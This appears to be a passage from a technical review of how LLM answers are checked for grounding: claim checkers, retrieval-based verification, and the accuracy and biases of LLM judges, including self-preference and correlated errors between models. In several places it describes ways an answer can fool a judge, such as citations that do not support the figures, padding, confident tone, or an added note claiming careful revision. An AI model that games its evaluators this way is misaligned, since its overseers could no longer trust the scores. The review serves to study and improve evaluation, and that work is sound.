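*MiniCheck* (2024) describes one of these small checkers, with 770 million parameters. It reads a document and a claim, and labels the claim supported or unsupported. It labels a claim unsupported both when the document contradicts it and when the document doesn't mention it, so a system for correcting errors needs another step to tell these cases apart.

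Most of the difficulty comes from claims that are nearly supported. In the paper's example, a travel expert says on television that airlines can't control the weather but should settle their labour problems. A generated summary says that airlines blame both on factors beyond their control, "but experts disagree", when the expert disagrees only about labour. To train the checker to detect such gaps, the researchers had GPT-4 write pairs of sentences that supported a fact only when read together, and build documents from them. They then removed one sentence of a pair and had GPT-4 rewrite the document, producing a very similar text that no longer supported the fact. About 14,000 of these artificial examples, plus 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset, were enough to train the checker.

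The test combined ten sets of human-labelled claims, about 13,000 in all. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims it flags, so guessing would score 50%.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 |
| MiniCheck | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1% | $165 |
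| AlignScore, an earlier small checker | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6% | $4.75 |

MiniCheck almost matched GPT-4's accuracy at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. The comparison includes only large models from early 2024 or before, so it doesn't show how a small checker compares with current ones. Accuracy varied widely with the material, and no checker scored above 60% on answers to questions written by specialists.

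A checker with an overall score of about 75% still makes many mistakes. Suppose an answer contains 100 claims, 20 of them unsupported, and the checker catches 75% of the unsupported claims and passes 75% of the supported ones. It will flag 15 unsupported claims and 20 supported ones, so deleting every flagged claim would remove more supported claims than unsupported ones.

Splitting sentences into atomic claims before this step made little difference. It raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points while doubling its cost, and it lowered MiniCheck's score by 1.4 points. Splitting may still be necessary for finding evidence, and it shows which part of a sentence fails the check, whereas MiniCheck gives the whole sentence a single label.

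Speed matters if the check has to run before the user sees an answer. *Token-Level Truth*, a post from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, describes a small checker that marks unsupported words in an answer. The checker takes about 125 milliseconds with 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of source text and about 365 milliseconds with 16,000. These are the developers' own figures, and they don't measure accuracy.

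Some systems use a test that takes less computation: they compare the embeddings of an answer and its source. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) set thresholds on the similarity scores to catch nearly all hallucinations, then counted how many good answers were also flagged. In the test with artificial hallucinations, none were. On three collections of real model output, the embedding methods flagged 50%, 88% and 100% of the good answers. An answer with one wrong date is still about the same subject as its source, so their embeddings are similar.

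### Newer systems that retrieve and verify

Frontier models with web access still make many ungrounded claims. Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average rate of such claims on HalluHard, but the rate was still about 30%. Several recent systems therefore add a verification step to retrieval, but their evaluations rarely show how much that step contributes.

One of the better-documented systems, by Haque and colleagues, answers from memory first and searches only if a critic flags the answer as doubtful. They tested it on 650 questions from five benchmarks. The outside judge, Gemma 3 27B, preferred the system's answers to those of plain Llama 3.1 8B most clearly on questions about who held a post in a given period (a win rate of 83.7%) and on numerical facts about the world (78.0%). Groundedness scores ranged from 78.8% to 86.4% on questions with a factual answer.

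The plain model had no search, so these win rates combine the effects of finding documents and checking claims against them. A comparison with ordinary RAG would have separated the two. Inside the loop, the same small Llama model checked its own answers, so an error it makes consistently and confidently could reach the user without any search.

*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2025) combines retrieval with Chain-of-Verification for engineering documents. The model drafts an answer from retrieved standards and design files, writes a verification question for each claim and answers each question from the same documents. If the model's confidence is low, the system retrieves more documents and tries again. It shows the user any claims it can't verify, with a warning.

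The paper reports FActScores of 55.9 for Chain-of-Verification alone, 60.8 for retrieval alone and 71.4 for the combination. Dhuliawala and colleagues published the same three scores on a different task, for the draft, joint and factor+revise versions of Llama's biographies respectively. The claimed 28% improvement appears to come from the same figures, since 71.4 is 28% higher than 55.9. Unless there is an explanation for the match, these scores are no evidence that the system works. In a separate evaluation, five mechanical engineers rated 100 answers and gave the combined system 4.6 out of 5 for factual accuracy, against 3.8 for Chain-of-Verification. These ratings are more useful evidence, but the sample is small and the engineers did not rate retrieval alone.

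### How source-based checks fail

A search query can repeat a mistake in the draft. Gao and colleagues give the example of a text that says Georgia is called the Peach State but California produces the most peaches. A search for that sentence found an article that repeated it, while the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that disagreed. The researchers then compared neutral questions with searches for whole sentences. By an automatic measure, support for factual answers after editing was 54.9% with questions and 52.1% with sentences. For conversations, it was 29.4% with questions and 19.6% with sentences. The two methods were nearly level on reasoning texts.

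The user's question can contain a false premise too. Someone might ask why the artists' letter in *Le Temps* praised the Eiffel Tower, and a system that searches for reasons may well find some. Haque and colleagues call a persistent fault of their system "False-Premise Overclaiming". In one of their benchmarks, 39% of the questions rested on a false or unresolved premise. They suggest checking whether a question can be answered before searching, but leave this to future work.

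The source itself can be wrong or out of date. The newer peach article said that South Carolina had overtaken California, and RARR edited the text to match. California still grows the most peaches, by a wide margin, so the neutral question led RARR to replace a true statement with a false one. Favouring recent pages would not have prevented this, because the wrong article was the newer one. Alansari and Luqman conclude that retrieval-based detection methods are extremely sensitive to the quality of their sources. Joseph attributes 8% of the engineering system's mistakes to outdated standards, even though the system ranks documents by authority and date.

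One remedy is to ask a further question about what has changed. In one example from the CRITIC paper, ChatGPT had named Darryl Keen as chief fire officer of Hertfordshire, and a search found a page showing that he held the post until July 2021. The model then searched for his successor instead of accepting Keen as the answer. The paper doesn't measure how often such follow-up searches help.

A checker that reads only part of a page can miss the evidence. CRITIC's first query about the fire officer returned an extract from the fire service's Wikipedia article, but the extract didn't name anyone. RARR reads only four sentences at a time. HalluHard's judge opens the full page, but its lead over SAFE, which reads only snippets, was too small to show that this helps.

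A passage can be about the right subject and still not support the claim. RARR started with a correct text saying that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. It found a page inviting viewers to watch the series on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and changed the text to say that MeTV aired it in those years. The nostril example in RARR's prompts has a similar weakness, because the text is about sleep but the passage gives an average that isn't specific to sleep.

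RARR's agreement step is meant to prevent this. Without it, the system changed a sentence about how a starfish reached the Great Barrier Reef, replacing ocean currents with ships' ballast water based on a passage about invasive species in general. Removing the step lowered support on factual answers from 54.9% to 50.6% but slightly raised it on reasoning texts. Less of the original text survived in every case. The step's clearest benefit is therefore preventing needless edits, though the MeTV case shows that it doesn't prevent all of them.

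Grading only the final answer can hide this kind of error. CRITIC lists as a success a question about whether the musician Badly Drawn Boy or the band Wolf Alice has more instruments per person. The retrieved passages mostly listed band members. The model derived a ratio from them, concluded that Wolf Alice had four people and one instrument, and still gave the answer in the answer key.

A system can also delete a true claim because it found nothing to support it. Few people write that video games require electricity, for example, and RARR's searches for such obvious statements tended to return pages on related subjects. RARR avoids deleting them by editing only when a passage disagrees with the text. When nearly all of a factual answer already had support, it left the text unchanged 90% of the time. But this rule also keeps false claims that no page contradicts. If a search found nothing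 on claims 4 and 5 of the Eiffel Tower answer, RARR would keep both and a system that requires support would delete both, although only claim 5 is false. Joseph's system labels such claims unverified and passes them to the user.

Even a good correction can leave an answer wrong if other statements depend on the old version. RARR was given a text in which Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand and so needs only one hand to count to five. It corrected the number to four but left the conclusion unchanged. Gao and colleagues suggest a further edit for logical coherence but did not test it.

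## How does an LLM judge assess grounding, and how often is it right?

In many systems, an LLM judge decides whether a source supports a claim. In recent comparisons, LLM judges agreed with human experts on about 66% to 88% of decisions. They do best when they are given a source or a correct answer and asked a narrow question. They are much less reliable when they have to depend on their own knowledge.

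### What a judge receives and returns

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described three formats for an LLM judge: scoring one answer, choosing between two answers, and grading against a reference. Many newer tests use a list of criteria instead.

| Format | What the judge returns | Main weakness for checking grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Score for one answer | A number, such as 7 out of 10 | The number mixes grounding with other qualities |
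| Choice between two answers | First, second or tie | The better of two ungrounded answers still wins |
| Label against a reference answer or document | A verdict, such as "supported" | Someone has to supply the reference, and it may be wrong |
| List of criteria | Yes or no, or a partial score, for each item | The judge checks only what the list mentions |

When an LLM judge picks the better of two answers, its choice may not show which criteria decided it. The pairwise prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) lists six factors to consider: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It gives them no weights, so a detailed answer with a wrong date can beat a plainer one that gets the date right.

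Criteria make the judge's task more explicit, but their wording matters. In *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on finance work, GPT-5.2 scores criteria such as "the response grounds financial figures in cited sources" from 0 to 1. An answer might satisfy the judge by attaching a citation to every figure, even if the sources don't support the figures. Fan and colleagues found many such citations, so criteria meant to test grounding should require the judge to compare each figure with its source.

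For a claim and a document, a label is the most direct format. A prompt for claim 2 of the Eiffel Tower answer could read:

> Decide whether the source supports the claim. Use only the source, even if you believe it is wrong. First copy the words in the source most relevant to the claim, or write "none". Then choose a label: "supported" if a reader who accepts the source would accept the whole claim, "contradicted" if the source conflicts with any part of it, and "not mentioned" otherwise. Return only the fields "evidence" and "verdict".
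>
> Source: The Eiffel Tower stands on the Champ de Mars in Paris. Gustave Eiffel's company built it out of steel for the World's Fair of 1889.
>
> Claim: Eiffel's company built the Eiffel Tower for the World's Fair of 1900.

The judge should return:

`{"evidence": "for the World's Fair of 1889", "verdict": "contradicted"}`

With the same prompt, the judge should label claims 1 and 3 "supported" and claims 4 and 5 "not mentioned". A judge that learned in training that the tower is wrought iron may reject claim 3, despite the instruction to use only the leaflet.

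### Why agreement with people isn't accuracy

Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could replace people in comparing chatbots. They collected about 3,000 expert votes on answers to a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, and about 30,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. GPT-4's choices matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

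That result helped justify using LLM judges for opinions about quality. It is much weaker evidence that they can judge facts, because a judge with the same preferences as voters who don't check sources will also make their mistakes.

In a small test in the same paper, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing it each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 judgements, it accepted a wrong answer as right. It failed 6 times when prompted to reason step by step, and 3 times when given a reference solution. In at least one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately but was misled by the wrong answers in its prompt. Chain-of-Verification hides the draft from the model to avoid this problem.

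*JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on 350 pairs of answers, where the better answer is the objectively correct one rather than the one people prefer. GPT-4o, prompted to write its own answer before comparing the two, chose correctly in 56.6% of pairs. It scored 75.0% on maths but only 50.7% on knowledge questions, which is close to chance. Reward models, which developers train to score answers one at a time, got 59% to 64%, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). These models all date from 2024, and newer ones should do better. The gap between subjects is more likely to generalise, because a judge can check maths by redoing the calculation but has to rely on memory to check a fact.

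Financial professionals have since tested this more directly. They wrote 160 hard business and finance questions with full answers, and marked 1,200 model responses for correctness. The responses were to either these questions or difficult ones from Zheng and colleagues' set. Without a reference answer, LLM judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves. Showing the judges an expert's answer largely solved the problem.

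If the generator got a question wrong because it is hard or obscure, a judge that checks facts from memory is more likely to get it wrong too. Having an expert write a reference for each question can remedy this, but it is expensive, so it suits testing a system in advance better than checking its answers to users.

### Judging an answer against a document

When the user supplies a document, the judge can check the answer against it and in principle doesn't need to know the subject. FACTS Grounding, a test that Google DeepMind released in December 2024, gives a model a document of up to about 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. Three judges from different developers (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first version) then read the answer alongside the document.

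The three judges first check eligibility, meaning whether the answer deals properly with the request. Without this check, a model could get full marks for one safe sentence, and factual precision is easy to exploit in the same way. The judges then check whether the document supports everything in the answer. The final score is an average over the three judges, partly because a judge may favour answers from its own model family. Averaging reduces the effect of one judge's bias, but it can't correct a mistake that all three make.

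FaithBench (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested how well detectors find subtle errors in summaries by ten models, in which people had marked the hallucinations. Even the best detectors scored close to 50%. But the researchers had deliberately picked summaries on which popular detectors, including GPT-4o as a judge, disagreed, so at least one of them had to be wrong on each summary. The result therefore applies to borderline cases and is far too pessimistic for ordinary summaries. It does suggest that running a second detector and looking for disagreement is a reasonable way to find the cases a person should read.

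A judge can also give a verdict without using the evidence. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested this on 26 models that judged answers to questions about images. Each judge scored an answer from 1 to 10, then scored it again after the researchers had blacked out the image, deleted the question as well, or swapped in an unrelated image. A judge that relies on the evidence should give a second score close to 1. The table shows how far the scores fell, as a share of the largest possible fall, for three judges in their reasoning modes.

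| Judge | Black image | Black image and no question | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 99% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19% | 20% | 30% |

GPT-5.1 would typically still give more than 7 to an answer it had rated 9 when it was shown neither the question nor the image. The test used images, and the same models may behave differently with text. Anyone who uses a judge on documents can easily run a similar check by giving it the wrong document and seeing whether its verdicts change.

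### Reading the accuracy figures

A judge can have a high rate of agreement with humans and still be useless. Suppose human reviewers find that 20 of 200 answers are ungrounded. A judge that passes every answer agrees with them 90% of the time but catches none of the 20. A judge that flags 16 of the 20, along with 27 of the 180 grounded answers, agrees with them only 84.5% of the time.

| Measure | Judge that passes everything | Judge that flags 43 answers |
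|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 90% | 84.5% |
| Sensitivity (share of ungrounded answers it flags) | 0% | 80% |
| Specificity (share of grounded answers it passes) | 100% | 85% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the two rows above) | 50% | 82.5% |
| Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance; 1 is perfect) | 0 | 0.43 |

The first judge has higher agreement but catches nothing. The second is much more useful, though only 16 of its 43 alarms (37%) are correct. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), a test of shopping agents, reports all of these measures, except that it does not list raw specificity by name, and adds the share of alarms that are correct. It compares 700 decisions by an LLM judge with human labels, after an expert settled the disputed cases. It claims only that the judge is valid for that benchmark, and such a comparison cannot establish more.

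A judge's accuracy depends heavily on the question it is given. For *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a test of systems that synthesise research, 11 doctoral students supplied more than 300 labels. The judge agreed with their majority view 83.3% of the time when labelling key facts, 71.4% when choosing the better organised of two reports, and 65.9% when deciding whether a reference was important. HalluHard's judge, which reads the source itself, agreed with its two annotators on 87.9% of claims.

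In *FrontierFinance* (2026), which covers long financial tasks, giving the judge a detailed marking guide raised the correlation between its scores and the experts' from 0.20 to 0.63. Part of that gain may reflect a weak starting point, because someone without financial expertise had written the prompt for the quality scores. Human graders using the guide agreed much more closely with the lead expert, with a correlation of 0.97.

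Rank correlation also can't show whether a judge's scores are too high or too low, because it measures only whether two sets of scores put the outputs in a similar order. A judge that gave every output two points too many would have a perfect rank correlation with the experts, but would pass many answers that they would fail. In *BizSage* (2026), which describes a system for business research, GPT-4o and five people with doctoral-level training scored 100 outputs. The rank correlation was above 0.75 on every criterion, with grounding among the strongest. The paper concludes that GPT-4o's scores are well calibrated, but these correlations can't establish that.

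Judges may be less reliable on text by models than on text by people. *BenGER* (2026) tested a judge on solutions to German legal problems. On 15 solutions written by models, its kappa for pass or fail was 0.40, and its marks were off by an average of 13 points. The judge passed a statistical test of whether it could replace a human marker on solutions by people, but failed it on solutions by models. That sample of 15 is very small, but in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, which covers 20 collections of human judgements, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) also found that judges' performance depended on whether a person or a model had written the text. They conclude that researchers should validate a judge against people before using it.

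Comparing judges with each other cannot replace checking them against human labels. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four judges (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) ranked 23 models on Brazilian examinations for prospective magistrates. Their agreement was 0.984 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, and each judge cost $4.43 to $5.91 per model. All four also gave nearly full marks to answers written using the official marking guide, so they can recognise an excellent answer. Neither result measures how often they miss a subtle error, because judges that overlook the same errors will produce the same ranking. Some human labels are therefore necessary, and *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no statistical correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

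### Getting a finer score out of the same judge

Most judges return a single number, the score that the model considers most likely. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use the probabilities of the other scores too. If p(v) is the probability that the model assigns to score v, then

score = Σ p(v) × v

An invented example shows the difference:

| | Chance of a 3 | Chance of a 4 | Chance of a 5 | Usual score | Weighted score |
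|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 30% | 60% | 10% | 4 | 3.8 |
| Answer B | 10% | 60% | 30% | 4 | 4.2 |

The usual method produces a tie, but the weighted score ranks B higher. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands, coarse scores left 27% of comparisons tied.

Researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare successful and failed attempts at the same task. It gave the successful attempt a higher score in 73.1% of pairs when they used only the most likely score, and in 77.5% when they used the probabilities of 20 possible scores. Averaging 16 repeated evaluations raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%. Judging three criteria separately and combining the results gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one criterion alone.

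These gains are modest, and they come from tasks where an agent either succeeds or fails. Kwok and colleagues also applied the method to robotics and medical tasks, but not to grounding. As they point out, a finer scale gives the judge no new information. It preserves uncertainty that rounding would discard, so it should help most when the judge is unsure whether there is an error.

### Order, length, tone, authority and language

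Some biases affect a judge regardless of who wrote the answer, and the best known is sensitivity to the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed both answers to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65.0% of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in 30.0%. Claude v1 was consistent in only 23.8%. This is a hard test because the two answers were similar, and they note that even people sometimes couldn't tell them apart.

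The standard way to correct for the effect of answer order is to ask the judge twice, with the order swapped, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of judgements. Kwok and colleagues use fewer comparisons to choose the best of many answers. They arrange the answers in a ring and compare neighbours, so that each answer appears once in first place and once in second, then compare the rest with the leaders. With 20 answers and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons, against 190 for every possible pair. Swapping removes the effect of order, but a judge can still prefer the wrong answer both times. Labelling one claim at a time avoids the choice between two positions, although the place of a reference answer in the prompt can still affect the verdict.

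Length can also sway an LLM judge. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by adding reworded copies of their list items. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 in 8.7%. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) ran a similar test on five small open models that compared summaries. Padding one summary shifted the verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points. Rewriting it in a more confident tone, with the same facts, had the same effect.

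They compared two remedies. One told the judge to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. This made it slightly more susceptible, with shifts of 8 to 14 points, perhaps because confident prose looks like fluency. The other, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages they rest on, without giving a verdict.
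2. The system locks the notes, and the judge scores each summary from them alone.
3. The scores, added up, decide the verdict.

With the notes locked, padding and confident tone shifted the verdicts by no more than 2 points. When shown two paraphrases of the same summary, the judges correctly declared a tie in 82% to 94% of cases, while judges with the plain prompt almost never did. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and all five models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the size of the benefit for a leading model is unknown.

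The same influences can affect scores for single answers. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the presentation of answers to 4,500 questions but kept the answers' content the same. Seven judges scored them from 1 to 10. The figures below are average score changes for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the more easily influenced judges.

| What changed | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
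|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Academic-style citations (authority) | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Scholarly tone | +0.17 | −0.07 |
| Reported opinion of earlier reviewers | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| A note on how carefully the author revised the answer | +0.78 | −0.57 |

The judge lowered scores for unfavourable cues more readily than it raised them for favourable ones. It even lowered its scores when a note said that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful. But a sentence claiming careful revision, which any generator can add, raised the score by more than three-quarters of a point. GPT-4.1's scores changed much less. Unfavourable cues lowered them by 0.36 points on average, and favourable cues had no measurable effect.

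A system should remove such notes, source names and reviewers' opinions before the judge sees the answer. It can't remove citations, because a judge needs them to assess grounding, but the judge should open the source instead of taking the citation as a sign of quality. Xu and colleagues also found traces of the bias inside the open models. Signals from Llama's internal state predicted which scores would drop, with an AUROC of 0.82 on three question sets not used to build the predictor, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that only read the text. A system could use such a predictor to send doubtful verdicts to a person, but only if it can access the judge's internal state.

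An answer's language can also affect the judgment. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, gave seven judges, including GPT-5.1, a right and a wrong answer to each of more than 11,000 exam questions. When one answer was in English and the other in one of 14 other languages, most judges tended to favour the English answer, whether or not it was right, even though the prompt told them to ignore language. Unfamiliar wording explained only part of this preference.

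Even when both answers were in the same language, judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in African ones. On some tests in Swahili and Yoruba, Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller of two Qwen3 models did little better than chance. The gap was narrowest in mathematics and engineering and widest in subjects such as psychology, business and economics. Translating everything into English might help, but translation can introduce errors. Anyone who relies on a judge in another language should first measure its accuracy in that language.

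### Do a judge's reasons explain its verdict?

Many judges add a short explanation, which Zheng and colleagues counted among the method's advantages. An explanation helps a person review the verdict only if it gives the real reasons for it. To test this, Tapwal and colleagues showed a judge two summaries, one from a language model and one from an older program, with the labels swapped, and then revealed the true labels. Judges with the plain prompt changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases. The summaries had stayed the same, so their qualities can't explain the change, whatever reasons the judge gave.

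Most of the pairs were paraphrases of similar quality, which makes a verdict easy to overturn. But when the plain-prompt judges saw only the false labels, their verdicts barely moved towards the summary the labels favoured. With locked notes, the share of verdicts that changed after the correction fell to between 5% and 22%.

Explanations seem to follow such cues more readily than verdicts do. When one summary had padding, 30% to 55% of the plain-prompt explanations used language that matched the cue, such as praise for detail, according to an automatic measure. Padding shifted the verdicts by at most 11 points. Tapwal and colleagues warn that the measure depends on the scoring tool and doesn't establish what an explanation means.

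A judge's explanations also call for caution because a judge that could give either of two scores will justify whichever one it produces. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025), which trains judges to reproduce the spread of human opinions, lists this as a limitation of its method because the explanation covers only one sampled judgement, not the rest of the distribution.

A quoted passage is easier to check than a stated reason. If the judge rejects claim 2 by quoting "for the World's Fair of 1889", a program can confirm that those words are in the leaflet, and a person can easily see that they conflict with the claim's date of 1900. The quotation may not be what led the judge to its verdict, but a reviewer can use it to assess the claim without trusting the judge's explanation of that verdict.

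## What goes wrong when the judge shares the generator's biases?

A judge that is the same model as the generator, or a close relative of it, can be too lenient with the generator's answers. Researchers have proposed three explanations. The judge may favour text because the text is its own, which is self-preference bias in the strict sense. It may favour any text that resembles what it would have written, whoever wrote it. Or it may have learned the same falsehoods as the generator and so accept them as true.

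These explanations call for different remedies. Hiding the author's identity may stop a judge from favouring its own work. But a judge that has learned the false claim that French artists welcomed the Eiffel Tower will pass claim 5 whoever wrote it.

### Does a judge favour text because it wrote it?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model compared its own summaries with those of another model or a person, without being told who wrote each one. When two models judged the same pairs, the average probabilities they gave to their own summaries summed to more than 1, so at least one of them was overrating its own work. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time when asked which summaries it had written.

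The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using examples from 500 articles. Both reached more than 90% accuracy, and the better a model recognised its own text, the more it favoured that text. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. Panickssery and colleagues suspect that recognition causes the preference but acknowledge that a correlation can't prove it. When they swapped the labels showing which model wrote each summary, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary falsely labelled as their own on one set of articles. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other set or for Llama 2.

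*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of such labels from the effect of the text. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 sentences. Each model did this 30 times, and all ten then rated the selections from 1 to 7. The models wrote no text of their own, so the judges had no writing style to recognise.

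Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Controlling for the quality of the selections and the generosity of each judge, and leaving out two judges whose scores hardly varied, reduced the measured self-preference to 0.003 points.

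Labels had a much larger effect. Selections scored about 4.9 when the prompt labeled them "your own selection" and about 4.5 when it labeled them the work of "another language model", regardless of their actual source. All ten judges shifted in the same direction. Choosing story elements has no right answer, so the effect may be smaller when a judge checks facts. Still, a self-refinement prompt that labels the draft as the model's own could make the model's criticism more lenient.

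### Does a judge favour text that looks familiar?

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared eight models' choices with human votes from Chatbot Arena. When people preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other model's answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. The paper measures bias as the difference between these two rates. GPT-4's was 0.52, the highest of the eight models.

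According to the counts in the paper, GPT-4 preferred its own answer in 90% of the 2,238 comparisons, only slightly more often than people did (88%). But it missed most of the cases in which its own answer was worse, and those are the cases a verifier has to catch.

To find out why judges favor their own answers, Wataoka and colleagues looked at perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to a model. A low value means the text is close to what the model would have written. Most of the open models they tested preferred answers with low perplexity, and several did so more strongly than people did. At a given perplexity, whether the judge had written the answer made little difference. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so what looks like self-preference may be a preference for familiar text. They could not measure perplexity for GPT-4, the model with the strongest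 bias, so the explanation remains untested for that model.

If familiarity is the cause, a judge may be biased even when it is a different model from the generator. Developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers, and the small model learns to write in a similar way. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested judges related to the model that wrote the training answers. Either the two were the same model, one inherited from the other, or both belonged to the same family. The judges favoured models trained on those answers. This bias was stronger for smaller trained models and hardest to detect on subjective questions.

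Anyone choosing a judge therefore needs to know where the generator's training data came from, and developers don't always publish this.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A judge that doesn't favor any model's output can still pass a false claim if it has learned the same falsehood as the generator. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models give the same answer when both are wrong. The study covered more than 350 models and found 60% agreement on some benchmarks, according to Kohli (2026) in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. By comparison, two models picking at random from the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

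Some of this agreement obviously arises because the models are related. Two Llama models, one built on the other's text-only relative, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed on 99.9% of their shared errors, although nobody has publicly stated a direct connection between them. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that such correlation makes models less useful for checking each other.

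*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions with ten options each and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, about 23% of them, on average, would have chosen the most common one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. Some of these cases may be due to errors in the answer key, which would produce the same pattern.

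These figures are compatible with the finding of Tan and colleagues that Llama 3.1 70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's consistent errors. Tan and colleagues counted all the questions that Qwen consistently got wrong, including those Llama got right. The 60% figure applies only to questions that both models got wrong, and multiple-choice questions have few wrong answers to choose from. A second model can therefore catch many of a generator's errors even if the two often give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

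### What shared errors do to a check

In an invented example, a draft contains 100 claims, 20 of them false. Two verifiers check it, and each deletes every claim it rejects, including 4 true ones. The verifier that shares few errors with the generator catches 16 of the false claims, while the one that has learned many of the same falsehoods catches only 8.

| | Few shared errors | Many shared errors |
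|---|---|---|
| False claims caught | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| True claims rejected | 4 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Share of the draft that the verifier rejects | 20% | 12% |
| Claims left | 80 | 88 |
| False claims left | 4 | 12 |
| Share of the remaining claims that are false | 5% | 13.6% |
| Share the same verifier would reject if asked again | Almost none | Almost none |

The final answer contains three times as many false claims when the verifier shares many of the generator's errors. Using the same verifier to score the answer would not reveal this, because it has already passed every remaining claim. It would also make the original draft look more accurate, because it rejected only 12% of the draft's claims, compared with 20% for the verifier that shares fewer errors.

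Measuring the judge's accuracy beforehand helps only if the test includes the kinds of mistakes the generator makes. A judge that catches 80% of an unrelated model's false claims may catch only 40% of those made by a related model. The test should therefore use the generator's own errors, labelled by people or against reliable sources.

### How much self-preference does a model deserve?

Strong models often do write the better answer, so a judge with a high rate of self-preference may be right rather than biased. To tell the difference, researchers compare the judge's choices with gold judgments, which are independent verdicts on quality from people, an answer key or other models.

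Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, define self-preference bias as the judge's assessment of its own answers minus the gold assessment of the same answers. If a judge prefers its own answers in 70% of comparisons with a rival, and the gold judgments prefer them in 60%, only the extra 10 points count as bias, because the quality of the answers accounts for the other 60.

Scores need another correction because some judges overrate every model's answers. If a judge scores its own answers 0.5 points above the gold scores and other models' answers 0.2 points above, only 0.3 points are self-preference. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) makes this correction with a regression, a statistical model that estimates each influence separately. Trained annotators rated more than 5,000 answers from nine models on six qualities, including faithfulness,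 and the same models then judged the answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings justified, and also favoured other models from their own families. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers.

The correction is only as accurate as the gold judgments. If those judgments come from other models that have learned the same falsehood as the judge, an answer that repeats it will seem to deserve its high score, and the measurement won't show the bias.

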